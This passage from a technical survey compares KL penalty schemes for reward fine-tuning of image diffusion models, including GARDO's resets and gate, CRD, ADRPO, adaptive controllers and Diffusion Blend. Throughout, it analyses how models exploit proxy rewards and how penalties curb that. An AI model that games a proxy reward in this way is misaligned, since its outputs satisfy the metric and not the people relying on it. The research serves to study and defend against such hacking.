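The paper counts six of its metrics as unseen, including the aesthetic score and ImageReward, which the tables above omit. On GenEval, GARDO raises ImageReward from 0.83 to 0.95 and leaves the aesthetic score about level, at 5.09 against 5.07. But the gate uses these same two models as auxiliary rankers to decide which images to penalise. Although training doesn't maximise their scores directly, damage that both models miss could go unpenalised and wouldn't show up in either score.

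The diversity column has a similar problem. GARDO uses distances between DINOv3 features both to train the model and to measure its diversity. Adding the diversity weight raises the score from 19.98 to 24.95, above the reference model's 21.84, which shows that the training signal worked as designed. A different feature network would be a better test of whether people would see more variety. The column is a fair test of the run without the diversity weight, which scores 19.98, below the fixed penalty's 21.73.

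That leaves PickScore, the CLIP score and HPSv3 as independent evidence on image quality and fidelity, along with the score on whichever of the two tasks the model didn't train on.

### Matching on reward

The bigger weakness is that the runs are compared at the same number of steps. At 2,000 steps the fixed-penalty model has reached 0.81 and GARDO 0.95. A model that has learned less has usually degraded less, which may explain the fixed penalty's lead on HPSv3. The fixed-penalty model may also have still been improving when the run was cut off.

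There is reason to suspect the cutoff. Without the standard deviation, the fixed-penalty model's penalty per nat is equivalent to 0.01 points of GenEval score on every prompt. In Liu and colleagues' runs at 0.04, it was equivalent to between 0.005 and 0.02 points, depending on the spread within the group. The penalties are similar if both programs measure KL in the same units, and Liu and colleagues' penalised model did reach 0.95. Zheng et al. (2026) report in *DiffusionNFT* that Flow-GRPO needs over 5,000 steps to reach that score, although a step may not involve the same amount of training in different codebases.

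GARDO's developers come closest to a matched comparison in a smaller experiment, where they replaced GRPO with the DiffusionNFT training method.

| GenEval with DiffusionNFT | Steps | Proxy reward | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| Fixed β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| Fixed β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
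| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

Here the fixed-penalty run trained for three times as long. Its proxy reward rose from 0.72 to 0.90 and its HPSv3 fell by 1.47 points, so its early lead over unpenalised training came partly from having learned less. GARDO beats the longer run on both proxy reward and HPSv3. This is the best evidence in the paper for the method, though it seems to rest on one run per row. Every model in the table is also far less varied than SD3.5-M, which has a diversity score of 21.84.

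Other papers compare methods at matched scores. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trains every method to an aesthetic score of about 6.0 before comparing the other metrics. *iADD* (2026) reports diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38 and reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285. The DPOK-style KL penalty it tested reduced reward hacking but did not match the paper's own method, which has no KL penalty. GARDO's developers could make a matched comparison without further training if they kept their checkpoints. Their GenEval run must have passed 0.81 on its way to 0.95, and its HPSv3 score at that point should be compared with the fixed penalty's 10.17.

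### The counting test

The only experiment with several fixed coefficients tests counting. Training used prompts with one to nine objects, and testing used prompts with ten and eleven, counts the reference model almost never gets right.

| Method, 2,000 steps | Accuracy on trained counts | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, before training | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fixed β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
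| Fixed β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Accuracy on the trained counts falls steadily as β rises, which fits the complaint that the penalty slows training. On the new counts of ten and eleven objects, however, the model with β at 0.01 matches the unpenalised one, despite being 0.21 behind on the trained counts. Only the heavier penalty lowers accuracy on the new counts. GARDO adds 0.10 on ten objects and 0.03 on eleven, so most of the ability to count past nine comes from ordinary reinforcement learning with little or no penalty. The test has no image-quality scores, so it can't show how much quality any of the models gave up.

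### Why resets remove the bound

A fixed KL penalty limits how far a model can move from the reference and still improve the objective. The fine-tuned model scores better than the reference only if its gain in reward exceeds β times its KL, so the KL must be less than the gain divided by β. On GenEval, the reference scores 0.63, so the gain can be at most 0.37, which limits the KL to 37 nats at β = 0.01.

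After a reset, the same limit applies only to the distance from the new reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for language models, if every stage between resets reaches its optimum, the model after t stages is the original one reweighted by exp(t·r/β). This is the tilted distribution for a coefficient of β/t, so twenty stages at 0.04 have the same optimum as one long run at 0.002. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equivalence.

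The pass/fail prompt from the first section, with 20% of the reference model's images correct, shows what happens to the measured divergence. With β at 0.5:

| Stages completed | Pass rate | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.006 | 1.60 |

The KL that the program penalises and logs shrinks towards zero while the distance from the original model keeps growing. The KL values for the first two stages, 0.47 and 0.23, add up to 0.70, but the distance after those stages is 1.27. In this example the distance levels off at 1.61 nats, but only because the model has run out of incorrect images to drop.

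A real network has no such stopping point, because it can also drift in ways that raise the reward very little. Suppose each of 20 stages moves the model's predictions in the same direction by 0.25 nats and raises the reward by 0.01, just enough to offset the penalty at β = 0.04. For Gaussians with equal spread, the KL grows with the square of the shift, so the total KL from the original model is 20² × 0.25 = 100 nats. A penalty against a fixed reference would allow 0.2/0.04 = 5 nats for the same reward. The gate loosens the limit further, since nine images in ten carry no penalty.

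GARDO's text-rendering run shows a hint of this drift. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, its accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while every other score except the CLIP score fell. HPSv3 went from 9.75 to 9.51, PickScore from 22.41 to 22.31 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. These changes are small, and a run with a fixed penalty might show similar ones over the same steps.

### What resets gain in language models

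Huang and colleagues favour resets because they make training easier. With a fixed reference, getting near the highest reward requires a weak penalty, and they prove that the model can then become very unlikely to produce its best answers while its average reward is still rising. A strong penalty with resets avoids this because each stage is a short, easy step. Their full guarantees cover simplified language models and concern the reward being optimised, so when that reward is a hackable proxy, reaching its optimum faster is not obviously good.

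Ackermann and colleagues tested resets with a design close to Gao and colleagues' gold-score experiment. They trained four language models to summarise Reddit posts against a learned reward, and a separate gold model judged the results. Resets raised the win rate over reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for the smallest Pythia model, and by 8 and 16 points for two others. They made almost no difference for the fourth (82.0% against 82.5%). For the smallest model, Ackermann and colleagues also plotted gold score against KL from the *initial* model, and the runs with resets did better than those with any fixed coefficient they tried.

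Since the optimum is the same on paper, the gain must come from the path training takes. Lowering β to β/i in stage i while keeping the original reference closed only part of the gap. Ackermann and colleagues think that long stages let training settle in regions where small changes to the network hardly affect the reward and where the learned reward is more accurate. They reset every 200 steps and found that longer stages worked even better but took more compute. GARDO resets after at most 100 steps, and sooner if the KL climbs, so its stages may be too short to benefit. On a second task, answering general instructions, resets did no better than an ordinary penalty. They won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons at three model sizes, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for the penalty.

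### Placing GARDO on a reward–divergence curve

The KL in GARDO's training log can't serve as the horizontal axis, because it returns to zero at every reset. A plot that used it would place a heavily changed model next to the original. Each saved checkpoint's divergence from the original SD3.5-M has to be measured separately, in the same way for every method. LoRA keeps the compute for these measurements low.

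Resets also change the label on each point. With a fixed penalty, each converged run gives one point for its β, so a curve takes several runs. With resets, β alone is a poor guide to where a model ends up, because the number of stages matters as much. In the exact theory, the model at the end of stage t is the tilted distribution for β/t, so the checkpoints of a single run would trace the frontier from left to right. GARDO's gate and diversity weight both pull the model off that path, so its checkpoints would trace a different curve, and finding how far below the frontier it lies requires remeasuring the divergence.

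## Coefficients that change by a rule during training

GARDO keeps β at 0.04 but varies which images it penalises and which model it measures them against. Other methods change β during training, some according to the measured divergence and others according to each image's reward. Comparing such a rule with a well-chosen constant β shows whether the rule improves results or only saves the work of choosing the constant.

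### Steering towards a target divergence

The earliest of these rules for fine-tuning generative models was developed for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages in a chosen style, with a penalty of β times the KL from the original model. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In theory each β gives one divergence for a given reward, so these runs must have stopped short of the optimum or used slightly different learned rewards.

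The remedy was to fix the divergence and let β vary. After each update, the program computes

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2,

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1·e. A model that has moved too far therefore faces a higher β, and a model that has barely moved faces a lower one. Because of the limit on e, β changes by at most 2% per update and needs 35 updates to double.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, had already tried a coarser rule as an alternative to clipping. If the measured KL is more than 1.5 times the target, β doubles. If it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. Anywhere in between, β stays the same. Here are both rules applied to the same invented series of measurements, starting from β = 1:

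| Measured KL ÷ target | β after Ziegler and colleagues' rule | β after PPO's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.980 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.960 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.951 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 | 0.970 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 | 0.989 | 0.50 |

Ziegler and colleagues measure the KL from the original model, as the image penalties do, while PPO measures it from the policy just before the update. PPO's target therefore limits the size of each update but, like GARDO's resets, doesn't limit the total distance from the original model.

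### Does the controller beat a constant?

Schulman and colleagues compared the options on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each. Each score below is an average over those 21 runs, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

| Method | Settings tried | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| Adaptive β | KL target of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
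| Clipping | ε of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |

The best adaptive setting beat the best constant by 0.02, a smaller difference than changing the target made. Any constant β between 1 and 10 did nearly as well as the controller across the benchmark's seven tasks, although Schulman and colleagues had argued that no single β suits different problems, or even the different stages of one problem. They do report a practical advantage of the controller, which is that the starting value of β hardly matters because the rule corrects it quickly.

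Ziegler and colleagues' slower rule is more sensitive to the initial coefficient. If the KL takes 70 updates to reach the target and the error stays at its limit throughout, β falls by 2% per update and ends at about a quarter of its initial value. If that is too low, the KL overshoots, and β needs another 71 updates to return to its initial value. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which used adaptive KL control to train a text model, still searched over initial coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because large divergences had tended to come with repetitive, reward-hacked text.

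Later projects have tuned the controller itself. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) raised the gain from 0.1 to 0.2, so β could change by up to 4% per update. *Pixelis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, uses a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error. The controller targets a KL of 0.15 nats per token, and the paper reports that it settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule. But the developer has to set three gains, limits on β and on the accumulated error, a smoothing constant and a warm-up period. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) keeps PPO's doubling and halving but limits β to between 0.01 and 5, which prevents a long run of small KLs from effectively removing the penalty.

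For image generators, a target-KL controller would automate the tuning that Liu and colleagues did by hand, adjusting β until the divergence stayed small and nearly constant. A target in nats would also be easier to transfer between papers than a coefficient, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. But a program that averages the KL over an image's numbers would still need a far smaller target than one that sums it. The developer would also still have to decide how much divergence is acceptable, as with Liu and colleagues' rule.

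### A divergence budget

*KLip-PPO* (2026) describes PPO's adjustment of β as a dual gradient step. The term comes from constrained optimisation, where the problem would read: maximise the average reward, subject to KL ≤ Δ, with Δ a budget in nats. The standard method attaches a price β to the constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier. It alternates between improving the model at the current price and adjusting the price:

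β ← max(0, β + η · (KL − Δ)),

where η is a step size. This is dual ascent. The price rises while the model exceeds its budget, falls while it underspends, and stops moving when KL equals Δ.

The pass/fail prompt from the first section shows the eventual effect of this rule. Suppose the budget is 0.47 nats, η = 0.5, the coefficient starts at 1, and the model reaches the exact optimum before each adjustment.

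| Round | β | Pass rate | KL in nats | Next β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The coefficient β settles at 0.50, and the final model is the one that a constant β of 0.5 would have produced. This holds in general. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the best model within a KL budget is unique and is a tilted distribution, so each budget has its own coefficient (their α is 1/β). They also prove that any model within the budget whose reward is within ε of the best is at most ε/β nats from that optimum. At a budget of 0.47 nats, a model whose pass rate is 0.01 below the best possible is therefore within 0.02 nats of the tilted distribution. So no rule for adjusting β can reach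 a very different model that does equally well within the same budget.

A budget for each prompt, as Yang and colleagues define theirs, is an exception because it gives every prompt its own coefficient. On the prompt with a 20% pass rate, 0.47 nats corresponds to β = 0.5. On the prompt with a 1% pass rate, it corresponds to β = 0.30 and raises the pass rate to 21%, whereas a constant β of 0.5 would raise it only to 7%. But the average pass rate is slightly lower than with a constant coefficient at the same average divergence. It is 43% with both prompts at 0.47 nats and 44% with a constant β of about 0.39, which allows more divergence on the prompt where each nat raises the pass rate more.

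If all prompts share one KL budget, adjusting β can improve on a constant β only by changing the path of training or by making tuning easier. A budget is easier to tune when a developer knows how much divergence is safe but not the reward's scale. In practice, training also updates β long before the model reaches the optimum for the current β. The KL therefore lags behind β, and β can overshoot as described for Ziegler and colleagues' controller.

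Two papers on constrained diffusion models use dual ascent, but neither puts a KL budget on reward fine-tuning. In *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024) train a model on one dataset while bounding its divergence from other chosen data distributions, such as images of an under-represented group. They measure KL from each data distribution to the model, the reverse of the direction used in the reward fine-tuning penalty. They prove that the constrained problem has the same optimal value as its dual, and that the best model is a mixture of the data distributions, with weights set by the multipliers. With one constraint and a multiplier of 0.25, for example, 80% of the images come from the main distribution and 20% from the other. A tilted distribution instead reweights the reference model's images.

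Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, constrain the average value of given functions over the generated samples, such as each user's data rate in a wireless network. They update the multipliers on these constraints during sampling, once per denoising step. They prove that the multipliers reach a neighbourhood of their optimal values, and that the samples' distribution approaches that of a sampler given those values in advance, up to a fixed error. β is a constant temperature in this method, and the multipliers that change are those on the average-value constraints.

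### Fixed timetables

A fixed schedule, such as halving β every 500 steps, requires no measurements during training. If the reference model stays fixed, the exact optimum depends only on the final β, so a schedule can help only by making that optimum easier to reach. If the current model becomes the new reference at each stage, the earlier values of β also matter, because the tilts from each stage add up. For example, stages at β = 1, 0.5 and 0.25 raise the log-odds of a correct image by 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, about the same as a single stage at β = 0.14.

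None of the image methods described so far changes β on a schedule during training. Despite its name, Jena and colleagues' Annealed Importance Guidance changes the reference model's weight over the denoising steps of one image, after training. The closest test is Ackermann and colleagues' language-model experiment, in which lowering the coefficient during training helped, but less than resets did.

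### Centered Reward Distillation

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, scale the penalty on each image by that image's reward. Their method, CRD, fine-tunes SD3.5-M and builds on the DiffusionNFT code. Like Deng and colleagues' PRDP, it is a regression that matches log ratios to rewards in such a way that the unknown constant Z cancels. PRDP subtracted one sampling run from another, whereas CRD subtracts the mean of a whole group:

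1. The program draws 24 finished images for a prompt, using ten steps without added noise, and standardises their rewards within the group.
2. It adds fresh noise to each image and asks two networks, the current model and a recent copy of it, to predict the velocity. If the current model's error is smaller than the copy's, the image has become likelier, and the difference between the squared errors gives an estimate of the log ratio.
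3. It subtracts the group mean from the rewards and from the estimates, then trains the current model to make the two sets of numbers agree.

The recent copy follows the current model during training, so the reference it provides is continually reset. As Huang and colleagues had done for language models, Zhu and colleagues derive that the tilts compound from one epoch to the next. When they let the copy follow too quickly, the KL from the original model became large and unstable, and images for text prompts collapsed to plain lettering on flat backgrounds.

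CRD therefore adds a second penalty, with weight β_init, that anchors the model's velocity predictions to those of the original SD3.5-M. The original model's predictions use classifier-free guidance at a scale of 4.5, while the model in training runs without guidance. Zhu and colleagues chose a guided anchor because the unguided model is much weaker, and a strong pull towards it would work against the reward. Zheng and colleagues' sweep on Z-Image, where stronger penalties towards an unguided reference lowered DeQA, fits this reasoning. If there were no reward signal, CRD's anchor would train the model to imitate guided output without using guidance.

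### Strength that rises with the reward

The adaptive part is a single multiplication. With the raw reward r(x) between 0 and 1, the anchor's strength on image x is

β(x) = r(x) · β_init.

For GenEval, β_init is 0.08, so the anchor strength is 0 for an image that scores 0, 0.06 for one that scores 0.75, and 0.08 for a perfect one. The reward only sets a weight on an image that already exists, so no gradient passes through it, and the model can't directly lower its penalty by making worse images.

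Zhu and colleagues reason that a strong anchor would slow the large correction that a low-scoring image needs, while a high score may mean the model has begun to exploit the reward. They note that their approach agrees with *GARDO*, which also exempts most images from the penalty. Unlike GARDO's gate, CRD uses only the proxy reward, so it cannot distinguish a good image from one that exploits the reward.

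The rule also acts as a schedule, because the average reward rises during training. In Liang and colleagues' runs, SD3.5-M without guidance started at 0.20 on GenEval, and CRD finished at 0.93. The average penalty strength over a batch would therefore rise from about 0.016 to 0.074, though these figures are rough because GenEval's training reward gives partial credit. Ackermann and colleagues tried the reverse, coefficients that fall during training.

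*Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) also uses a reward-weighted KL penalty, on a diffusion model that generates crystal structures. In a test with a target density of 18 g/cm³, a larger overall weight on the penalty kept the chemical compositions more varied but slowed the rise in reward. Without the penalty, training could fail and the model could produce chemically unreasonable crystals. The test varied only the overall weight, so it doesn't show whether weighting by reward helped.

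### Results on GenEval and text rendering

Zhu and colleagues trained for 360 optimiser steps on GenEval and 720 on text rendering, and computed the held-out metrics on DrawBench. The Flow-GRPO rows show the runs with Liu and colleagues' fixed penalty.

| Training reward | Method | Proxy reward | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SD3.5-M | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
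| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 0.274 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 | 22.07 | 0.253 |
| GenEval | CRD | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 0.284 |
| Text rendering | Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 0.282 |
| Text rendering | DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 | 0.196 |
| Text rendering | CRD | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |

CRD preserves image quality far better than DiffusionNFT, most clearly on text rendering, where DiffusionNFT's ImageReward drops from 0.87 to −0.81. However, CRD's text accuracy is 0.05 lower. If anything, the comparison understates CRD's advantage, because Zhu and colleagues report DiffusionNFT at an early checkpoint, before its reward hacking became severe.

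CRD's quality gain over Flow-GRPO, which uses a constant β of 0.04, is small. On GenEval, CRD has higher aesthetic, PickScore and HPSv2.1 scores but a slightly lower proxy reward and ImageReward. On text rendering, the two reach the same accuracy, and Flow-GRPO matches or slightly beats CRD on every other metric except the aesthetic score, where CRD leads by 0.01. Sampling CRD's models with mild guidance raises their ImageReward to 1.05 and 0.97, about level with Flow-GRPO's. So a constant coefficient has already produced models of this quality. CRD's clearer advantage is speed, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to training on freshly noised images instead of stored sampling runs.

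The adaptive rule still required tuning. Zhu and colleagues used a β_init of 0.08 for GenEval, 0.1 for text rendering, and 0.01 when they trained on PickScore, the CLIP score and HPSv2.1 together. Liu and colleagues had also chosen a smaller coefficient for a preference reward than for GenEval and text rendering.

### The missing control

All of CRD's main runs use the adaptive strength, so the table can't separate its effect from those of the centred regression, the guided anchor and the slowly moving copy. Two smaller experiments, which use groups of 6 images instead of 24, come closer to isolating the effect of the adaptive strength.

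In the first, Zhu and colleagues varied β_init. Smaller values sped up training, while larger ones usually gave better-looking images. In the second, they compared training with and without the adaptive scaling, and report that it speeds up progress with minimal loss of quality. For both, they show proxy-reward curves and sample images but no held-out scores.

The speed-up in the second experiment may come from a smaller average coefficient rather than from adaptation. Because the reward is never above 1, scaling by it can only weaken the anchor. If the reward averages 0.6 over a run, a β_init of 0.08 acts on average like a constant 0.048, and the first experiment shows that a smaller constant also trains faster. GARDO's gate raised the same problem, since it also lowers the total penalty.

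Zhu and colleagues did sweep β_init, but they don't report a fixed coefficient matched to the adaptive run's average strength. Three runs would settle what the rule contributes:

- a constant equal to β_init times the average reward over the whole run;
- a strength of β_init times the current batch's average reward, the same for every image in the batch;
- the published rule, with a separate strength for each image.

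If the second run beats the first, the rising schedule helps. If the third beats the second, which images carry the penalty also matters. As with GARDO, the runs should be compared at equal proxy reward.

Zhu and colleagues also added the adaptive anchor to DiffusionNFT and trained on GenEval at several values of β_init. They report high rewards with fewer of the blank white backgrounds that otherwise appeared. This is evidence that an anchor to a guided reference helps a second training method. It is weaker evidence that the adaptive scaling helps, because they describe no DiffusionNFT run with the same anchor at a constant strength. The nearest comparison is Zheng and colleagues' sweep of constants in DiffusionNFT-style training, which found no consistent benefit from a stronger penalty but used a different generator and reference.

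### The opposite rule

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, move the coefficient the other way. Their method, ADRPO, sets it to

β(x) = β₀ − A(x),

where A(x) is the advantage, the image's reward minus the average for its prompt. Better images get a weaker penalty and worse ones a stronger penalty. They tested it on a two-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3 with a velocity anchor.

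The algebra of their loss shows what this does that a constant would not. The reward term is A·‖v − u‖², where v is the model's predicted velocity and u is the velocity that leads to the image. With a negative advantage, this term pushes v away from u, and only the anchor holds it back. If both terms apply at the same noised image, the loss is smallest when v has moved a certain fraction of the way from the reference model's velocity towards u. That fraction is A/β₀ under ADRPO and A/(A + β₀) under a constant coefficient. For β₀ = 1:

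| Advantage | ADRPO's coefficient | Move under ADRPO | Move under a constant of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| −0.9 | 1.9 | −0.90 | −9.00 |

A negative number means the model moves away from the image. With a constant coefficient, a bad enough image pushes the model arbitrarily far, and when the number is below −1 the loss has no minimum. ADRPO's stronger penalty on bad images keeps the push proportional to the advantage. CRD needs this protection less because its regression gives each image a finite target even when the reward is low. This difference may be why two opposite rules can both appear to work.

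ADRPO's direction looks riskier for reward hacking because a hacked image also scores well above its group, so ADRPO would weaken the penalty on it. GARDO's gate is designed to penalise such an image. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ADRPO's rule as letting the model exploit reliable reward signals while staying cautious with noisy ones, but a high advantage doesn't show that a reward is reliable.

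ADRPO is easier than CRD to test against a constant coefficient, because advantages average zero within a group. Before any clipping of extreme advantages, ADRPO's mean coefficient stays at β₀ throughout training, so a run at a constant β₀ has the same average strength. Fan, Wei and colleagues report that ADRPO trades off reward against diversity and against divergence better than ORW-CFM-W2, an earlier method with a fixed coefficient. However, ORW-CFM-W2 also weights images by a reward that is never negative, so it can't push the model away from bad images. The comparison therefore changes both the reward term and the coefficient. Using ADRPO's own reward term with a constant β₀ would isolate the effect of the rule.

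## Diffusion Blend: choosing the strength after training

The penalties described so far, fixed or adaptive, all act during training, so a developer who wants a different strength has to train again. Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Blend*, try to avoid this. They fine-tune a model once, at a basis coefficient that they write α and that appears here as β. The user then picks a factor λ when generating images, and the output should resemble that of a model trained at β/λ. At λ = 0 it comes from the reference model, and at λ = 1 from the fine-tuned one. A λ above 1 imitates a weaker penalty than the one used in training. (In Jena and colleagues' sweep, λ was the penalty weight itself, so a larger λ had the opposite effect.)

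### Why one model could be enough

The tilted distribution at β gives each image exp(r/β)/Z times its reference probability. Raising that factor to the power λ gives exp(λr/β), apart from a constant, which is the factor for the coefficient β/λ. So the optimum at any other strength is a mixture of two known distributions:

p*(β/λ) ∝ p_ref^(1−λ) · p*(β)^λ.

In the pass/fail example, the tilt at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of a correct image by exp(2) = 7.4. Squaring that factor gives 54.6, the factor for β = 0.25, and taking the square root of 7.4 gives 2.7, the factor for β = 1. All three rows of the earlier table can therefore be computed from the reference model and any one of the trained models.

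*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) proves this for language models and applies the mixture to each word as it is generated. An image generator can't do the same directly because nobody can compute the probability of a finished image, so Cheng and colleagues had to find a rule for the denoising steps.

### The derivation

Suppose someone could draw images from the tilted distribution and add noise to them. The probability of arriving at a particular noisy image x_t would be its probability under the reference model, times the average of exp(r/β) over the finished images that the reference model could reach from x_t, divided by Z. A denoising network in effect predicts the gradient of the logarithm of this probability, called the score. Taking the gradient gives

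score_β(x_t) = score_ref(x_t) + u_β(x_t), where u_β(x_t) = ∇ ln E[ exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t ].

The fine-tuned model is therefore the reference model plus a term, u_β, that pushes sampling towards noisy images likely to become high-reward images. Cheng and colleagues prove this for the exact optimum.

The push at β/λ is not simply λ times the push at β, because the reward sits inside an exponential, inside an average, inside a logarithm. Cheng and colleagues remove the obstacle by swapping the exponential and the average. The logarithm then cancels the exponential, which leaves

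u_β(x_t) ≈ (1/β) · ∇ E[ r(x_0) | x_t ].

This version is proportional to 1/β, so dividing the coefficient by λ multiplies the push by λ. The sampling rule follows:

score_(β/λ) ≈ (1 − λ) · score_ref + λ · score_β.

As in Annealed Importance Guidance, the program runs both networks at every denoising step and combines their predictions, but here the mixing weights stay the same throughout. At λ = 2, it doubles the fine-tuned prediction and subtracts the reference prediction.

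### Where the approximation fails

The swap is exact if x_t determines the reward up to random noise whose distribution is the same for every x_t. It is also nearly exact late in denoising, when the noisy image almost determines the finished one. Cheng and colleagues bound the error by quantities that grow as β shrinks, and warn that the method might fail if the user lowers the coefficient dramatically, that is, chooses a large λ.

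For example, with the pass/fail reward, if a fraction q of the images reachable from x_t are correct, the exact push is ∇q · (e^(1/β) − 1) / (1 + q(e^(1/β) − 1)). The table gives the factor multiplying ∇q for a basis coefficient of 0.5, first for the exact optimum at β/λ and then for the blend.

| λ | Effective coefficient | q = 1% | q = 20% | q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 1.4 | 0.72 / 0.52 |
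| 1 | 0.5 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 2.8 / 2.8 | 1.05 / 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 34.9 / 12.0 | 4.6 / 5.6 | 1.22 / 2.09 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 99.5 / 30.0 | 5.0 / 14.0 | 1.25 / 5.23 |

At λ = 5, the blend pushes less than a third as hard as it should on images that will probably fail, and about four times as hard as it should on images that will probably succeed. The exact push cannot exceed 1/q, but the blend's push grows in proportion to λ without limit. Pushing that hard on an image that is already nearly certain to pass can turn it into one the reference model would never generate.

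A very small λ is much safer. In this example, the blend's push can still be too strong or too weak by a factor of up to three, but the push shrinks to zero as λ does, so the output approaches that of the reference model.

### The experiment on regularisation strength

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPOK on ImageReward, using a KL coefficient of 0.1. They trained on only the 25 DrawBench prompts about colours, such as "A green cup and a blue cell phone", because the derivation assumes a converged model and training converges reliably on a set that small. They tested on 1,000 new prompts that combine colours and objects.

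They then trained separate models at other strengths and compared them with blends at the same effective coefficients:

| λ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective coefficient | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.05 |

In their plot, the blend's average ImageReward closely follows that of the retrained models, and the sample images look alike. They don't tabulate the rewards for each λ. Elsewhere in the paper, the reference model scores −0.22 on the test prompts and the model trained on ImageReward at 0.1 scores 0.41, so the curve must rise 0.63 points between λ = 0 and λ = 1. Above λ = 1, the largest λ only halves the coefficient, so the experiment barely tests the range where the method should fail.

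The paper's main experiment comes closest to a numerical check. It blends two models trained on different rewards, ImageReward and an aesthetic score called VILA. The experiment depends on the same swap, and Cheng and colleagues report scores for models retrained on each weighted combination of the rewards. The table shows the increase in weighted reward over Stable Diffusion, calculated from their scores.

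| Weight on ImageReward | Blended models | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The blend gets at least 92% of the retrained model's gain in total reward, but individual rewards can differ. At a weight of 0.2, the blend scores 0.05 on ImageReward and the retrained model scores 0.24, while their VILA scores are equal.

Cheng and colleagues treat the retrained models as an upper bound, but retraining doesn't always reach the optimum. They found prompts on which a retrained model produced the wrong colours and a blend with λ above 1 got them right. They compared the blend and the retrained models across strengths on reward and appearance, but not on divergence. Two models with equal reward can be at different distances from the reference model, so the similar results don't yet establish that the two methods share a reward–divergence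 curve.

### The same rule on other models

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) derives the same blend differently. It raises the two Gaussians for the next denoising step to the powers 1 − λ and λ, then multiplies them. The product is another Gaussian, whose mean is (1 − λ)μ_ref + λμ_β when the two variances are equal. This calculation is exact, but the method is approximate because it mixes each denoising step separately instead of mixing the distributions of finished images.

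For a larger test, they trained SDXL at six strengths from 500 to 10,000, using a method that learns from pairs of images and whose coefficients are on a different scale from those above. They then used each model to approximate the others on 500 prompts. For the 15 pairs with λ between 0 and 1, the blend's average PickScore differed from the retrained model's by 0.00036 on average and 0.0011 at most. These errors are small relative to the mean score of 0.23, but less so relative to the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014. Predicting the same average score for every model, regardless of coefficient, would have given a typical error of about 0.001, roughly three times the blend's.

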